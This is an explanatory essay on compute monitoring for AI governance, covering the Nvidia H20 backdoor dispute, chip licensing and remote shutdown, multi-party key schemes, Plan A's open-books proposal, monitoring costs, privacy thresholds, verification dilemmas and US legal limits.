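In 2025 the Chinese government alleged that an American AI chip, Nvidia's H20, contained the kind of hidden function that operators fear. Nvidia made the H20 for the Chinese market. The US government restricted its sale in April and lifted the restriction in July. About two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks" and provide documents. The regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

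The regulator based its case partly on American sources. TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* reported its claim that US experts had revealed mature technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely. Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip* reported that it also pointed to the Chip Security Act, then newly before Congress. A bill that would require tracking in future isn't evidence that existing chips have it, but it made the accusation easier to believe. Beijing may also have had commercial motives. Quartz notes that the US commerce secretary had said the sales would keep China "addicted" to American technology, which is a good reason for China to prefer its own chips.

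Nvidia immediately denied the accusation, then set out its position in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It argued that any built-in switch creates a single point of failure that hostile hackers could also use. Its example was the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to provide strong encryption with a backdoor for the government. Researchers found flaws that could have let others tamper with the system. Nvidia accepted monitoring software, however, as long as it runs "with the user's knowledge and consent".

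The denial didn't settle the matter. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that Chinese authorities had discouraged companies from using H20s, especially for government or national security work. Later that month Nvidia told some suppliers to stop work on the chip, according to a report cited in Quartz's *Nvidia reportedly paused production on H20 chip for China*. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reported Nvidia's statement that its chip sales to Chinese data centres were close to zero by August 2026. US restrictions and Chinese industrial policy also affected sales, so it is hard to say how much the security dispute contributed.

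Nvidia has since moved closer to compulsory monitoring. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs concluded that the company's fleet-monitoring software would do little against smuggling because operators could decline it, but foreign neoclouds will no longer have that choice. Martin reported that Nvidia announced the change alongside a new team for national security and global intelligence, which is unlikely to reassure Chinese officials. The software still can't switch chips off, but customers who have to install it are no longer consenting in the sense Nvidia meant in 2025.

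The Chip Security Act wouldn't create an off switch either, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) explains. But Representative Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027, under which each advanced processor would have to check that it has a valid licence before going online. Whoever issued the licences could then stop a chip by refusing to renew its licence, which is the kind of remote control that China's regulator alleged.

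### Who may switch a chip off

Licensing appeals to verifiers because it would work against data centres they don't know about. Baker and colleagues describe chips that would slow down unless they regularly received a signed confirmation that their owner was following the rules. Undeclared chips would get no confirmation and would soon be of little use. Meters and taps at declared sites can't achieve this. However, a hostile government could use the same feature to disable a rival's data centres in a crisis.

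Baker and colleagues discuss a proposed safeguard that would require several parties to approve any enforcement action. For example, five countries might each hold a signing key, and the chips would stop only if at least three countries signed the order. If an attacker had an independent 10% chance of getting each key, the chance of getting at least three would be about 0.9%, compared with 10% if one country held a single key. Requiring all five signatures would make misuse almost impossible, but would also give each country a veto, including any that was itself breaking the agreement. These figures are only illustrative, since allied countries would not act independently.

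The safeguard has to cover refusals as well as orders. If chips stop when their licences expire, withholding signatures can shut them down without any order. Requiring all five countries to sign each renewal would therefore let any one of them stop the chips. If only three signatures were needed, stopping the chips would take refusals from three countries.

Baker and colleagues also suggest a version in which the verifier can see licences but can't block them. The operator's government would issue licences from a small set of its own chips, and the verifier would monitor all communication with those chips. A secret data centre would have to request licences like any other, so the verifier would learn of it but couldn't shut it down. The licensing chips would be a target for sabotage, since every data centre in the country would depend on them. The government could guard against that by keeping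 spares in highly secure places, as long as the verifier could confirm where they were.

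## How much intrusion monitoring needs and who controls it

Treaty negotiators and lawmakers decide how many of these tools a verifier may use. How intrusive the monitoring is depends partly on who is covered, how often the verifier looks, how much it sees and who holds the results. A power meter outside a site runs all day but reveals little about the work inside, while an inspector who comes twice a year may read a company's code.

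### From a declaration to open books

| Regime | Who is covered | How often the verifier looks | How much it sees | Who holds the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | Developers above a threshold | When a company releases a model or reports an incident | What the company writes | The regulator and often the public |
| Periodic visits | Owners of declared sites | A few days a year | Buildings, chips, records and staff | The inspecting body |
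| Meters | Owners of declared sites | Continuously | Power use | The verifier |
| Taps with sealed evidence | Owners of declared sites | Continuously, with random checks later | Hashes of all the traffic and the contents of a small sample | The operator keeps the data and the verifier keeps the hashes |
| Open books | Every company that trains large models | Continuously | Code, experiments and training methods | Anyone |

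Sealing evidence lets developers record it without an inspector having to read it all. One of Cankaya's example rules would have developers give an independent body a cryptographic commitment to every saved copy of a model and the data behind it. The body could check any of these later but would read almost none. The discussion under Cankaya's draft includes a cheaper variant for sites that train together, in which the verifier taps fibre links at random. It compares this to a "panopticon", a prison whose inmates never know when a guard is watching. The operator has to behave as if the verifier were collecting all the data, though it collects only some.

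How intrusive monitoring must be also depends on the rule. A ban on all large-scale AI research would need only declarations and physical inspections, because any busy research cluster would be a violation. Rules that allow some research and forbid the rest need much closer monitoring.

### Plan A

Plan A, the managed slowdown mentioned earlier, is the most detailed proposal for open books. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The United States and China would agree to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until about 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, the two countries would begin by taking joint control of the supply of new chips, tracing existing ones through sales records and moving nearly all of them into licensed data centres that both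 could audit. Each country would still regulate its own companies.

The *AI 2040 transparency plan* divides these data centres into two kinds. Inference centres would run approved models for customers. Research centres would do all the training and experiments, and monitoring devices from both countries would make sure that companies logged their work there. Model weights and some training data would go into a sealed database that no person could read. Everything else, including code and the AI systems' written reasoning, would go into a second database from which anyone could request material. The public could also buy computing time to run their own experiments on unfinished models.

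To protect the weights, the research centres would limit outgoing data to about a megabyte a second. A thief could still copy out a one-terabyte model in under 12 days at that speed, so the cap isn't enough by itself. The thief would also have to outbid everyone else for the bandwidth and hide the weights in files that anyone could inspect.

In the July 2026 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project explained why the group prefers this to government auditors. A company that expects an auditor once a month could break the rules between visits. A few auditors might also accept dangerous work that a company describes as safety research. If the logs are public, rival companies can examine them, and they have the expertise and a reason to complain.

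The transparency plan compares this arrangement with two more secretive ones and estimates how much progress in algorithms would leak from each.

| Arrangement | Who can see the research | Estimated share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Anyone | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors inside a secured site, while the public gets redacted reports | 47% |
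| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave the site or send information out | 14% |

The group calls these estimates very rough and says it lacks security expertise. If the estimates are about right, filtering would leak nearly half of the secrets, because researchers leave with ideas in their heads, and publishing everything would leak about 20 percentage points more. Keeping most of the secrets would mean confining the staff, which is a different kind of severe intrusion.

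Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, written by a researcher at METR, describes the limits of auditing today. For a recent report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR had to justify each question to the companies first, so it couldn't just ask them to describe their training in detail. The companies could also redact what they had shared. For months only a few METR employees could discuss all the evidence, and one who tested a company's defences from the inside had to hide the results from a manager for three weeks.

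The same researcher concedes that full openness would essentially destroy very valuable intellectual property and give up much of the American lead over China, and expects that third-party auditing is more likely. The AI Futures Project expects opposition from leading companies and much of the US executive branch. It also admits that if companies had to publish their safety research, they might avoid work that could embarrass them.

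### What 99% coverage would leave out

Kokotajlo says that about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centres that governments could require owners to declare. Alexander says the group thinks it could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Epoch AI's researchers have covered less than half, so declarations and sales records would have to supply most of the rest. Sales records miss smuggled chips, and those in China may make up 3% of the world's stock. China could declare them if it joined an agreement, but the United States would struggle to check that it had declared them all.

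Even 1% is a lot of computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the equivalent of 16 million H100s was in operation at the end of 2025. If a state gathered 1% of these, or 160,000, in one place, they could perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at the speed used in earlier examples. That is 50 times the European threshold and about the size of the largest training run of 2025.

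Plan A therefore can't guarantee that nobody crosses a given threshold in secret. It aims to keep the monitored projects well ahead of any hidden one. Alexander writes that, by the group's calculations, a project with the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a runaway acceleration in AI research. Kokotajlo adds that if so little hardware could produce superintelligence in two years, the largest companies could already do it in months, and the lack of any agreement would be the more urgent danger. The argument is persuasive about the relative speed of monitored and hidden projects, but it isn't very reassuring if even a modest secret model would be dangerous.

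### What monitoring would cost

Kokotajlo estimates that developing and making the first monitoring equipment would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that each new data centre would then cost perhaps 0.1–1% more. For a $39.3 billion site like Amazon's in Indiana, that would be $39–393 million. Cankaya sets a looser limit of 10% for a similar system. Both figures are for equipment that nobody has yet built at scale.

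Kokotajlo notes that governments could start without any monitoring devices. They could switch off the chips and send people to check that the chips were cold, while engineers spent 6 to 18 months on a crash program to build monitored sites. This would be far more expensive than the devices. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, leaving 16 million H100s idle would waste about $770 million of computing time a day, or $140 billion in six months. Governments could avoid most of that loss by paying for the devices before they need them.

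### How a threshold protects privacy

A high compute threshold exempts most people from monitoring. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that only a small number of companies have the computing power for the most advanced models, so a verifier looking only for projects of that size needs no information about anyone else's computers. Kokotajlo says Plan A wouldn't require tracking down laptops or small startups' servers.

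This protection weakens as algorithms improve. The table below gives the number of H100s that could train a dangerous capability in 90 days, assuming that the training takes 10²⁶ operations today and that efficiency keeps improving at one of the two annual rates mentioned earlier.

| Operations needed | H100s for 90 days | Who might have that many | Years from now, at sixfold a year | Years from now, at 2.5-fold a year |
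|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | The largest technology companies | 0 | 0 |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | Many AI companies | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 10²⁴ | 320 | Startups and universities | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| 10²³ | 32 | One university laboratory | 3.9 | 7.5 |
| 10²² | 3 | One person with a workstation | 5.1 | 10.1 |

These trends may not last, and some capabilities may always need large runs. But if they continue, a regulator that kept lowering the threshold to cover the same capability would go from monitoring a handful of companies to monitoring private individuals within about five to ten years, even though each change would look like a technical correction. MIRI's proposed cap is already in the third row of the table.

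Alexander accepts that agreements of this kind become impossible once university hardware is enough to train a dangerous model. Stopping the underlying progress entirely could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general economic slowdown. Plan A therefore treats monitoring as a way to gain a decade or two, in the hope that advanced AI can be made safe by then. A government that adopted the monitoring without the deadline would already have the system in place when it reached the conditions in the table's lower rows.

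A threshold on training doesn't protect the privacy of people who use the monitored models. Kokotajlo says that customers' conversations would stay private under Plan A, but the transparency plan makes exceptions. Inference centres would have to log all work in dangerous fields, such as research relevant to engineered pandemics. Guards would take these records and some ordinary conversations to the research centres for safety researchers to study. Only customers of models behind the frontier could insist that nobody keep a record.

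Monitoring AI is harder to accept outside data centres. Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile devices that use AI in sensitive areas, such as weapons.

### More assurance, more exposure

The fourth premise of compute monitoring is that losses of secrecy, security and freedom can stay acceptable. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, doubts that better technology will be enough to keep them so. He starts with the talks on a nuclear test ban. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and an inspector sent to find out might also spy.

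Suppose that 50 tremors a year could have been tests and one of them was. Three inspections chosen at random would have a 6% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 14% chance. Instruments could not determine which risk the negotiators should accept. The two sides also disagreed about other things, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

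Daley applies this to an agreement in which the United States and China would declare and monitor every training run above a threshold. The problem develops in a loop:

1. To check that a run stayed below the threshold, the monitor asks for chip inventories, wiring plans and records of network traffic.
2. These also show how quickly the country could mobilise its chips and which sites do military work, so the country restricts access.
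3. The restrictions leave doubt about whether it is complying.
4. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use the doubt to demand stronger checks, and the loop starts again.

AI can speed up the loop by finding more in the same data. Reports that are harmless individually might reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments once somebody combines them with satellite images and hiring records. A country also has to consider what its rival could learn from stored data with future tools.

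Opponents of an agreement can use real doubts about whether monitoring would catch violations. In the nuclear test-ban debate, they pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible, but it depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and on hiding the digging. Daley expects similar arguments about secret training runs, some about real defects and others meant to kill the agreement.

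New START was agreed with narrow inspections, so the loop doesn't always prevent an agreement. Two of the regimes above also weaken the loop. Sealed evidence lets a suspicious verifier open an old record instead of demanding new access. Plan A avoids much of the loop by publishing the algorithms, which leaves fewer secrets to protect but also lets a hidden project use those algorithms.

Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means the monitored country should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, so that it doesn't have to trust them to ignore everything else. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but Daley considers it conjecture that this would work against a hostile state. Daley also wants experts from both sides to test proposed systems together before governments commit. Scientists did this before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban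 Treaty, but it took two decades. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful that early research can reduce the costs and the security concerns.

The fourth premise therefore looks most plausible when the verifier has a narrow question to answer, such as whether a known site is running a large undeclared training job. It looks weakest for rules about the content of research, because the verifier needs to see the ideas the company most wants to protect.

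### A fault or a cheat

Even with better filtering, a suspicious result could come from either cheating or an ordinary fault. Suppose ordinary faults cause an average of ten mismatches a month between a site's declared work and the verifier's re-runs, and cheating by the operator adds three more. In a typical month the verifier would see 13, which is well within the normal range for faults alone.

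Over a 90-day training run, the verifier would expect 30 mismatches from an honest site and see about 39 from a cheating one. Roughly one honest site in fifteen would have at least 39 by chance, so six or seven innocent sites among the 99 in Epoch AI's database would look just as suspicious. After a year of cheating, the total would be about 156 instead of 120, which would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times, but by then the operator would have had the finished model for nine months.

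A verifier that accuses every site above 38 would soon lose the operators' trust, and one that waits a year would find out too late. Daley, like Cankaya, proposes agreeing in advance on the stages of a response and on what counts as a serious breach. An unusual number of mismatches might lead to an extra inspection within days, and only a failed inspection would lead to penalties such as lost market access. The verifier could then act early, because the first response does little harm to an innocent operator. But the two governments would still need a body whose judgement they both accept when an inspection is inconclusive.

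Plan A has no such body at first. Kokotajlo gives the example of a Chinese company working on AI systems that keep learning after release. The Chinese regulator allows this work, but the United States considers it dangerous. Everyone can see the research, so the facts aren't in dispute. The two governments would argue, and the United States might impose tariffs. The last resort would be to destroy the data centres built since the agreement. This would be possible if their chips stopped working without a code from the rival country, or if the data centres were in third countries.

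The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan lacks a procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. A member of the Plan A team replied in the comments that openness and case-by-case bargaining would still be a significant improvement on the present, and invited proposals for something more structured. The reply is fair if the alternative is no agreement, but it is less convincing for a crisis in which each side has days to decide whether to destroy the other's computers. Kokotajlo's greatest worry is that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake, which could happen even if the monitoring worked perfectly.

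### The case against the monitors

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank, calls the comparison with arms control a "category error", because AI is a general-purpose capability and countries compete over the inputs to it: computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. Arms-control methods were made for counting and capping weapons. The objection is strong against a cap on chips, which would restrict hospitals as well as armies, but weaker against a rule that only requires declarations, since outsiders can count some inputs, including chips and factories.

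Critics also have reason to fear whoever runs the system. A regulator that can see every company's research could punish companies it dislikes or pass their secrets to companies it favours. It could also overlook a political bias that companies had trained into their models if it shared that bias. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* acknowledges these dangers and offers publication as the remedy, because courts, legislators and competitors could then check whether the regulator had treated companies fairly, whereas under filtered transparency they would see only redacted reports.

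Publication defends well against secret favouritism but poorly against open abuse by a government that can also close a data centre. Kokotajlo suggests giving the US government explicit powers over AI companies while letting the Supreme Court or a congressional committee review the president's use of them. That would help in a democracy with independent courts. In an international system, the other governments would have to provide the check, and they would have their own reasons to abuse it.

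Smaller companies would pay proportionally more. The three-rack testing room in Cankaya's design would add roughly 0.1% to the 2,300 racks at Meta's site, but more than a tenth to the 28 racks that a company with 1,000 chips would need at the same density. Plan A's auction for outgoing data would also favour companies with more money. In return, small companies could use their larger rivals' published methods and rent time in the research centres. A high threshold would spare most of them the cost, which is another reason to be careful about lowering it.

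US law limits what the government could require domestically. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal safety inspectors generally need a warrant to enter a workplace if the owner refuses. They don't need evidence of a specific violation, but can get a warrant by showing that they chose the business under a neutral general plan. Choosing data centres at random would fit this well, and there are also statistical reasons to do it.

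A requirement to publish research methods would face a harder legal test. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court ruled that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, so a government that discloses secrets it promised to protect may have to pay for them. The Court rejected Monsanto's claim for data it had submitted knowing that the law allowed disclosure. Congress might therefore be able to make publication a condition of a licence for future research, but companies could demand compensation for methods they had already developed in secret.
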